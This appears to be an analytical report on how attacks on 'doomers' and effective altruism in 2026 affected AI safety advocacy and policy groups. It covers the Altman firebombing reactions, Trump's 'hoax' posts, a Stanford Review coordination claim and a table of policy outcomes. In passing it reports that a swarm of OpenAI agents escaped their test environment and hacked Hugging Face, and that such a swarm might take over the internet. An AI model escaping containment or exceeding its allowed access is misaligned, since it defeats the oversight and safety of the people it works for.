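Most of the critics blamed what people had said or written about AI. The most important was Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and White House adviser on AI, because he helped shape national policy. On 12 April he wrote on X that doomers needed to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite" and that condemning the attack was not enough. Feiner reports in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* that Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose title he slightly misquoted.

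Krishnan's post partly bore out the insiders' fears. His accusation covered both protesters and research institutes that warn of extinction, since "doomers" describes the institutes at least as well as the protesters. But he connected them by their beliefs. He could have written the same post if PauseAI had never held a demonstration, because the book would still have been on sale.

PauseAI believes a movement can repair the damage from violence if its leaders disown the culprits at once. The movement's leaders did so after this attack, but the White House's adviser dismissed their condemnations as insufficient, which also weakens PauseAI's view.

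At a news conference on 13 April, Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, asked the nation to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, but did not say whose rhetoric she meant. Altman first pointed to a critical profile in The New Yorker, which he called "incendiary", and later said he regretted the word. He also wrote that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern about high stakes, and asked everyone to tone down "the rhetoric and tactics". "Tactics" might have referred to the protesters, though he did not say so.

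OpenAI's Chris Lehane was less clear about whom he blamed. He told The San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) set these remarks beside AI company heads' predictions of mass unemployment. Lehane also described two extremes, one promising everyone a home by the beach and the other, the "doomers", taking a dark view of humanity, so he may have been complaining about exaggeration in general. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) ran the remarks together, which made them sound like a direct accusation against doomers.

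People inside OpenAI disagreed about this. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, wrote publicly that it was bad to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and to suggest that they should not express their concerns. He softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks. Lehane did not name any protest group in the remarks Angelo and Duffy reported.

Tan blamed the widest range of people and groups, including insiders. He identified John Sherman as the Center for AI Safety's spokesman and quoted him as saying that people should walk to the labs and "burn them down", but didn't mention that the Center had parted ways with Sherman over such remarks the year before. He cited the cryptocurrency donation of more than $660 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received. He also blamed The New York Times for its coverage, and politicians for treating extinction as a serious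 subject for hearings.

Part of Tan's argument closely matches Anton Leicht's warning about shared funders. Tan wrote that organisations whose income depends on fear of extinction fund Discord servers and groups that give roles to people like Moreno-Gama. There is a real funding link, since FLI is PauseAI's largest funder, but only a tiny fraction of the $660 million can have reached PauseAI.

Tan blamed the same ideology for a shooting a few days earlier at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre. Someone had fired 13 shots at Gibson's door and left a note reading "No data centers". Police had released nothing about a suspect or motive, and people oppose data centres for many reasons unrelated to extinction, such as noise and electricity bills.

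### Weiss-Blatt and the protest groups

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose funding research David Sacks had used, came closer than other critics to blaming organised protest. She told Goldman that the views and actions of groups like PauseAI and Stop AI could radicalise people, and that the November lockdown had been a warning sign. She asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility for the results.

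Weiss-Blatt's examples were mostly of things people had said. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Sherman interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than people. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but objected that Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". She also blamed Yudkowsky for insisting that extinction is imminent. In Goldman's account, Weiss-Blatt did not argue that a march, a blockade or a hunger strike had influenced Moreno-Gama.

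Even so, her position had changed. In December 2025, writing about Kirchner, she told her readers not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI. Four months later she spoke of the two together. Insiders had feared that the groups would be confused with one another, and this is a small sign of it in a critic who knows their differences better than almost anyone in government. Both are protest groups, though, and she did not extend the charge to a think tank or a lobby group in that interview.

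Weiss-Blatt concluded from Moreno-Gama's Discord posts that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. His lawyers say he was mentally ill and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. Both could be true, because a person in psychosis can take the content of his fears from what he reads.

Wright, a journalist who writes about politics and technology, argued that people are not morally responsible for a crime their words provoked if they neither intended nor encouraged it. He thought it was still fair to ask whether certain kinds of speech make such crimes more likely. If so, he wrote, the causes could include the feeling that rich people are blocking regulation. His example was the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given to Leading the Future, the political committee that opposed Alex Bores. Wright had no more evidence about Moreno-Gama's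 motives than Krishnan did, but his argument shows how easily people can use the same crime for opposite political purposes.

### How the groups replied

The insider groups condemned the attack quickly. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, an insider nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He told The Washington Post, whose report the Inquirer carried, that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But insiders themselves make arguments about such high stakes, and he conceded that people can misread those arguments as a justification for extreme action. He said that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

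PauseAI condemned the attack too and banned Moreno-Gama from its server. Discord then banned him for what it called "off-platform behavior", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI accused "a handful of commentators" of using the attack to make the whole movement look extremist. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy he was worried that violence could make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Elmore complained of "being really smeared" and said the Discord server belonged to the global organisation, not PauseAI US.

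Stop AI said on 14 April that it had removed both its founders in 2025, and it repeated its commitment to nonviolence. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five co-leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about becoming too closely associated with the attack. She thought that made nonviolent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI made the same argument in its statement.

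Moreno-Gama's case fits that argument poorly, because he had found both groups and, if the prosecutors are right, neither diverted him from violence. But one case does not refute the argument, since nobody can know how many frightened people joined a march and never considered violence again.

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book about violent opposition to technology, told Goldman that there was a clear distinction between people who want to destroy technology by force and people who want a pause or regulation, and that it was "easy to conflate" them. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He argued that governments and companies would do better to engage with these groups, because the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored.

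Lubrano's distinction clearly separates PauseAI from Moreno-Gama's alleged crime. It does less to answer Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt, who claimed that telling people they will all soon die can lead a few of them to violence, whether or not the speaker wants it. They did not claim that PauseAI or Yudkowsky wanted violence.

### The meetings in Congress that week

The attack came at a bad time for PauseAI US, whose volunteers were about to gather in Washington for PauseCon, a conference that would train them to lobby and then send them to congressional offices. *PauseCon US*, the group's invitation, which went out before the attack, lists meetings and a demonstration outside the Capitol on Monday 13 April, and more meetings on Tuesday. Any politician who wanted to avoid people connected with the suspect had a weekend to cancel.

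The events went ahead on the planned days. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone reports that nearly 100 people attended the demonstration and that dozens of volunteers from 18 states met their representatives or the representatives' staff. De Simone organised the meetings, so he had an interest in describing them as a success.

*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), by a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who attended in a personal capacity, gives a more detailed account. The writer joined a meeting with the office of Representative Robert Menendez on Monday. Tuesday's meetings were with staff of Senator Andy Kim and Representative Donald Norcross. Norcross's office had asked to meet earlier than planned and sent two people instead of one. Representative Veronica Escobar's staff also met with the writer and De Simone, and Escobar dropped in between votes to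 say hello.

Two days after a White House adviser blamed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for an attempted murder, a congressional office discussed extinction with the writer, who had helped produce the book.

Some meetings may have been cancelled. According to the account, De Simone had scheduled meetings for "at least sixty people plus cancellations". This seems to mean that volunteers dropped out, but it could mean that offices did, and the account gives no reason. It also never mentions the attack, so the attack is less likely to have dominated the meetings.

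The only hostile remark from a congressional aide in the account was about China, not violence or protest. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who spoke at the training, recalled an aide asking whether he and his colleagues were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a pause by only one country would be foolish and that he wanted an international agreement, which apparently made the aide reconsider.

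This evidence is only partly encouraging for the insiders. The offices the writer describes all belonged to Democrats, whereas Krishnan advised a Republican administration. Aides' jobs require them to be polite to constituents, and the writer admitted that it was hard to tell how well the meetings had gone. An office might also have kept an existing appointment with a constituent but decided against another. Still, these offices had more reason to avoid PauseAI than to avoid any think tank. They kept seeing PauseAI's volunteers, so the attack probably did not make them turn away researchers with no connection to the suspect.

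Goldman, Duffy and Feiner reported no case of an official or legislator cutting off an insider group because of the attack. But they were writing in April, too early to notice a slow withdrawal, and the press does not usually report that an aide has stopped returning calls. FLI announced its grant to PauseAI US in May, so evidently it either did not consider the association too damaging or had already committed the money.

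### What one alleged attacker can reveal about lawful protest

Even if officials had shunned the insiders that spring, the attack would have been poor evidence that marches do harm. A person frightened enough of AI to attack someone over it is likely to look for others who share the fear, so his presence in a forum like PauseAI's does not show that the forum influenced him. If the forum did influence him, it was through a chat server, which PauseAI could have run without ever holding a demonstration.

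The shooting in Indianapolis and an apparent second attack on Altman's house, two days after the first, happened the same month and would also have made any loss of access hard to explain. An official who became warier of AI safety groups in late April might have been reacting to any of these, to the book, or to Krishnan's post.

Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, told Duffy that radical outbursts can give a movement's moderates more credibility. The research on violence is less reassuring, and it covers campaigns with many more participants than this one. A single crime is not enough evidence to tell whether moderates gained or lost credibility in this case.

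Congressional offices kept their appointments, which is more informative because a firebombing is a much stronger reason to cancel than a permitted march. Offices that could overlook the firebombing could probably overlook a march too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an official can excuse PauseAI for a stranger's alleged crime and still blame it for a march it planned and advertised itself.

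## What the Trump administration attacked in September 2026

In September 2026 President Trump joined the attacks on doomers, which until then had come mainly from advisers such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Officials who wanted to criticize the AI safety movement over protests already had plenty to cite. London and San Francisco had seen unusually large marches earlier in the year, and prosecutors had charged a man with trying to kill Sam Altman. On 17 September protesters marched past the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic again.

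### The calls to slow down

The administration was responding to the heads of AI companies. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned over the danger of superintelligence in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed, as millions learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher.

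On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk also wanted more oversight.

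In March, protesters stood outside these men's offices and asked them to promise a conditional pause. By September the men were calling for a slowdown themselves, so an official who wanted an alarming example of doomerism could cite them instead of a protester.

### What each official said

Trump first responded on a visit to Ireland, where he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day, Monday 14 September, he wrote a string of posts on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation, climate change and his two impeachments. He also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Vice President JD Vance and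 House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

Trump came closest to mentioning protesters when he referred to data centres. Humans First had organised protests against data centres that year, and he may have had protesters like these in mind. But he directed his criticism at Democrats and AI executives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The question fits poorly with Sacks's 2025 charge that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it.

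The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The slogan and the interview clip both appeared on the departmental account DoWCTO, so they may reflect the views of one office more than those of the whole department.

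The September coverage also included an older quote from Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes him on the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism next to the September slogan. The article doesn't date the quote, which Hegseth wrote on 27 February during a contract dispute with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company wanted two exceptions to the military's use of Claude, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In the same post, which an EA Forum user copied out in *Department of War*, Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of trying to "strong-arm the United States military into submission".

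The dispute had become personal before Hegseth's post. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that the Pentagon's top research official, the position Michael holds, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". Then in late August, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and against Hegseth and his department, according to *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026). When the department posted its slogan a few weeks later, it had reasons to resent Anthropic that were unrelated to activists.

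Sacks repeated his 2025 phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and now included former Biden officials in it. He argued that these EA-linked organisations wanted tougher rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors. The week before Trump's posts, he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast had suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They linked it to the coming election and the threat from open-source AI, presumably meaning that frightened customers would avoid free models and stay with the big companies.

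The table sorts the statements by the same six grounds as the earlier attacks.

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Charge | Closest grounds | Did the reported words mention protesters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 14 September | AI risk is a hoax, stoked by Democrats and welcome to China | Partisan ties | No, unless he meant opponents of data centres |
| Defense Department | Mid-September | Effective altruism is un-American | EA, but its ideas and not its funding | No |
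| Michael | Mid-September | AI safety comes from a dystopian ideology | EA, but its ideas and not its funding | No |
| Sacks | September | A rich network wants rules that would weaken America | EA funding, partisan ties | No |
| Hegseth | 27 February | Anthropic used EA rhetoric to defy the military | Lab ties, EA's ideas | No |

None of these officials mentioned a march, a blockade or a hunger strike in the remarks that reporters quoted. They did not mention the firebombing that targeted Altman's home either, although Krishnan had blamed doomers for it in April. It would have been an awkward example in September, when Altman was among those asking for a slowdown.

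The attack on effective altruism had also changed. In 2023, critics in Politico objected to who paid for congressional fellows, which a group could answer by finding other donors or publishing its accounts. Michael objected to what effective altruists believe. A researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would have trouble answering that objection, regardless of who paid her salary.

### The campaign against Dario Amodei

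Trump's allies then focused on Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that they were presenting him as the face of AI "doomerism" and a founding father of effective altruism. A memo making this case, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, had begun circulating there that week.

The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The shrimp remark refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare, including whether shrimp are conscious. The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient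 Giving. In the memo, the adviser called these connections "The Anthropic knot".

The usual charge about lab ties is commercial. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he meant that the company was spreading fear for commercial gain. According to the memo, however, Anthropic grew out of an ideological movement. An insider group with links to Anthropic is vulnerable to both charges. Public First Action, which took money from the company, could look like a business front to one critic and a cult's political arm to another. Epoch AI's main funder is the organisation Karnofsky once led, so the memo's reasoning could apply to Epoch AI even without a donation from Anthropic.

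Denying a connection to effective altruism has not helped Anthropic much. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruist", and her brother has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. Trump's allies still described him as its founder. They disregarded a distinction that Anthropic had drawn repeatedly in public, so they may also disregard the distance that insider groups keep from protesters.

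Chief executives Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all asked for a slowdown. Curi and Caputo's sources said Amodei made an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety, and he had already fallen out with the administration that year. Months earlier, some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting between him and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Amodei lost access, and Curi and Caputo's account of this involves no protesters. But the White House might respond differently to a think tank's director than to the head of a company.

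One Democratic donor was as hostile as the Republicans, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor had invested in an AI company and so had a financial stake in the argument.

People who want AI stopped also make the charge about lab ties. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. An insider group that loosened its ties to Anthropic would therefore weaken one argument that its critics on both sides use, while avoiding PauseAI would not affect that argument.

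The administration still dealt with the industry on safety despite the harsh words about Amodei, and on 29 September it announced a voluntary accord with AI companies.

### The march of 17 September

Officials speaking on 14 or 15 September could not have cited that week's protest, because it had not happened yet. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) announced the "Stop the AI Race" march for Thursday 17 September, the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco.

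Few people came to the rally. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a report for the local television station KTVU, put the crowd at about two dozen. The New York Post reported "a few dozen" people walking from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, where they wanted local officials to declare an emergency over AI. More than 40,000 people attended Dreamforce that week. The rally took its name from the group that had organised the March protest, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi had spoken to Campbell for the group at that time. The event page for the March protest listed 189 attendees, so turnout seems to have fallen sharply, even though alarm about AI was filling the news that month.

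The conservative site Legal Insurrection mocked the march four days later. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) called the marchers "a small but vocal contingent" and said the march took place on a Friday, although the local reports agree that it was on Thursday. On 26 September, Welborn (2026) reposted the opening of the article on HotAir, another conservative site. In that excerpt, Eastman's only argument that the panic was manufactured is that custom T-shirts and a "carefully curated message" suggest something other than a grassroots movement.

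A shared message and two dozen T-shirts are weak evidence of a rich backer, since most organised marches have a message and the shirts do not cost much. A backer trying to fake a popular uprising would presumably have paid for a bigger crowd. Still, this was the astroturfing charge Anton Leicht had predicted, and it shows that a critic will make it even without a donor to point to.

In the passage on HotAir, Eastman accused the marchers of being less spontaneous than they looked, but named no funder, think tank or lobby group. Insiders had feared the reverse, that critics would use marchers to discredit the insiders. HotAir also attacked the movement's money, but its target was a company. On 18 September, the day after the march, it published Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*.

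No official appears to have taken up Eastman's mockery. Trump seems instead to have influenced Eastman, who compared the marchers' warnings to earlier "mass hysteria" and linked that phrase to Legal Insurrection's article about Trump calling AI panic the next climate change hoax. The White House memo was circulating the week Eastman's article appeared. The memo's author could have used the march, but the contents that Curi and Caputo describe are about shrimp, veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds.

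That is only weak evidence that officials did not mind the march. Two dozen people marched in San Francisco, and most likely nobody in the White House noticed them. Leicht's forecast was about a large movement with rich backers, and this march was even smaller than those he thought too small to matter.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed attempt to prove coordination was *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to Wang, a network of political committees, charities, research groups and advocates exploited the Hugging Face hack, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July from employees of AI companies.

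Wang begins with Congress. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 agents had escaped their test environment. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. Wang notes that Anthropic ranks second on a list of Lieu's campaign contributors and first on Obernolte's. Companies cannot legally donate directly to federal candidates, so such lists add up donations from employees and political committees. The hack was also reason enough for a quick bill, and Lieu cited it in his press release.

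The open letter comes next. Wang counts 1,300 signatories and points out that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The rest of the evidence consists mainly of the careers and funders of people at these two groups:

- Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. From 2024 to 2025 he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.
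- Steven Adler of Guidelight once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. In April he gave money to a political committee that Public First largely finances, and Public First's main donor is Anthropic.
- Encode AI publishes a list of its financial supporters, which includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Some of these links are real but very weak. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so its money must have reached Longview more than a year before Hedley arrived. A donation to a committee that receives money from an Anthropic-funded group does not make Adler an agent of Anthropic. The two nonprofits did coordinate the letter, but Wang learned this from the organisers, who had publicly acknowledged the nonprofits' help. To show premeditation, Wang would need evidence of a plan that existed before the hack, which a list of shared employers and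 donors does not provide.

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) had made a similar accusation six weeks earlier. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued that Coxon had been a doomer long before he joined either company and that an EA network had helped him time his resignation for maximum effect. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. According to the account Goertzel set out to correct, Coxon also left two months before his shares vested. If so, resigning when he did would have cost him money, which makes a stunt less likely.

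Wang's article matters more than Eastman's for the insiders' standing, because Wang attacked an insider group, Encode, by name. Wang based the attack on an open letter, a list of donors and the people Encode worked with. Encode had not organised a march, but by autumn 2026 it had faced subpoenas from OpenAI and this investigation.

### The reasons for attacking effective altruism

The administration's own main reason was competition with China. Trump believes that the United States leads in AI and would lose that lead if it accepted any restraint, and Scribner reports that officials object to the safety views associated with effective altruism for the same reason. This is a policy argument that would apply equally to anyone who recommended a slowdown, whether or not they protested.

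Money and politics also mattered. Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and share prices slipped on the morning of his posts because investors feared a slower build-out. Forlini mentions the administration's concern that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

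Most voters had never heard of effective altruism when officials began talking about it. Forlini's explanation is that opponents of regulation attacked the movement to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to laws. The movement is easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey by the EA Forum, 70 per cent of its members were left-leaning, 75 per cent were white and about 69 per cent were male, and their average age was 32. A voter in Ohio who worries about AI and her job has little in common with them, and may feel less sure of her worry if she hears that it came from them.

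If Forlini is right, officials attacked effective altruism rather than the protesters because they expected voters to dislike it. They may have judged that attacking the protesters would be riskier, since many Trump supporters dislike data centres and big technology companies, and some had signed Humans First's letter in May. An attack on billionaires and shrimp would not offend those voters. This is a guess about motives, though, and it concerns what officials thought would work in public. They may have other, private reasons for avoiding an insider group.

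### What the polling showed

Forlini doubted that the campaign was working and wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Trump had not persuaded most of the public that the risk was a hoax. But Forlini's article appeared only nine days after Trump's posts and gives no earlier result from the same poll to compare with the 63 per cent. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the news about rogue agents were also pushing opinion towards alarm at the time. The public might have become more alarmed without Trump's campaign or, as Forlini suggested, the campaign might have drawn more attention to the danger.

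The figure is also about AI, not about effective altruists or the think tanks they fund. Even if the campaign failed to reassure voters, it could have made Republican aides reluctant to invite researchers whose salaries came from Coefficient Giving.

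## Whether insider groups lost access or influence

Lost access is hard to observe because aides seldom announce that they have stopped inviting researchers to briefings. But laws, orders and vetoes are public, and insider groups had a stake in most of the big decisions about AI between 2023 and 2026. If protests damaged these groups' standing, those decisions should have started to go against them, especially after protests that officials almost certainly noticed.

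### Wins and losses since 2023

Insider groups had early policy successes. Transformer, which shares a main funder with many of them, credits their quiet methods with President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which made AI companies more transparent, and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from the leading labs. It also says that safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the testing and transparency rules in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Trump later rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act.

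The table lists the main American and British decisions with the nearest protest to each.

| Date | Decision | Result for insiders | Insider groups involved | Nearest protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Gain | Advisers and researchers in and around government | PauseAI at Bletchley Park, two days later |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Loss | Center for AI Safety, Encode | Stop AI blockades OpenAI, same month |
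| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | Loss | None by name | Stop AI blockade, October 2024 |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws | Gain | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | PauseAI at Google DeepMind, June |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Gain | Encode, Secure AI Project | Hunger strikes, same month |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Loss | Defenders of the state laws | Hunger strikes, September |
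| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Partial gain | Encode | Hunger strikes, September |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six AI companies | Partial gain | None reported | San Francisco march, 17 September |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain proposes international principles on AI | Partial gain | ControlAI, which had lobbied for binding rules | San Francisco march, 17 September |

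Insider groups' results did not get steadily worse as the protests grew. The groups lost in 2024, when the protests were tiny, and made some progress in 2026, when the protests were larger. But AI protests took place every few months, so almost any decision would have fallen fairly close to one.

### Two bills on one governor's desk

Gavin Newsom's two decisions are the best comparison in the table. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not criticize the sponsors or protesters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had all opposed the bill.

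Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53 exactly a year later both followed conspicuous protests in San Francisco. Stop AI had blocked OpenAI's entrance in the same month as the veto, which could therefore be made to look like a reaction to protest. When Newsom signed SB 53, which Encode also sponsored, Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differed more than the protests did. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 also drew on the work of experts Newsom brought in after vetoing SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it. These differences are enough to explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second, without considering the protests. Newsom may never have heard of Stop AI, but if he had, its protests did not hurt Encode's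 standing with him for long.

### State laws and the federal government

The Senate's vote against the moratorium is harder to interpret because so many people could claim credit for it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it, and PauseAI says its American volunteers were among those who contacted their senators. Republican governors also objected because they had state laws to defend. Anton Leicht gave most of the credit to Steve Bannon's supporters and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The final vote of 99 to 1 overstates how much senators agreed, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

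The insiders were therefore on the winning side, with PauseAI, a protest group, as their open ally. PauseAI's help did not defeat their cause, but the win isn't evidence that any senator had a higher opinion of a think tank afterwards.

In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Later that month New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which puts safety and reporting duties on the developers of the most powerful models. She had first negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so the insiders got a weaker law than the legislature had passed. But she still signed it, only weeks after OpenAI's lockdown over the alleged threat by Stop AI's co-founder.

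Campaign spending was a more visible threat to such laws. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer, and later fought the campaign of Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. A state legislator considering a similar bill had more to fear from that kind of spending than from being associated with a hunger strike.

### The accord and the bill that Cruz blocked

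The administration's accord of 29 September 2026 came two weeks after Trump called AI risk a hoax. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, but it leaves open the possibility that these steps will one day become law.

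Insider groups had wanted outside audits for years, and SB 1047 would have made them compulsory. The accord was therefore a modest success for their ideas but not for their access, since the people reported to be at the White House meeting were politicians and company executives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far and does not credit safety groups or protesters with it.

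Dario Amodei was one of the signatories, five days after Axios reported that Trump's allies were presenting him as the face of doomerism. Public abuse evidently did not rule out including him. But Anthropic was too important to leave out of an agreement on AI, and a think tank director does not have that protection.

The companies later agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company was to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027. No deadline was set for the auditors to finish. Emil Michael, who in September had traced the push for AI safety to a "dystopian" ideology, was a vice chair of the government task force that met the companies. Despite that view, he took part in getting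 them to accept a version of one of the AI safety movement's oldest requests.

Congress did less. On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards and access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

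Cruz objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and insisted that federal standards also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also cited the race with China. None of these reasons concerns the reputation of safety groups. Cruz added that he was working on his own bill about catastrophic AI risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

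In March, Warner joined the attack on the bill to halt data-centre construction, and by September he was promoting his own safety bill. Holly Elmore would have predicted this sequence, in which a politician rejects the radical demand and offers a moderate one. But there is no evidence that the demand for a halt led to his bill, and the AI agents that hacked outside systems over the summer gave him reason enough to act. Senator Andy Kim, whose staff had met PauseAI US's volunteers in April, spoke in favour of Warner's bill. Among Republicans, Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release.

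### What British lawmakers did

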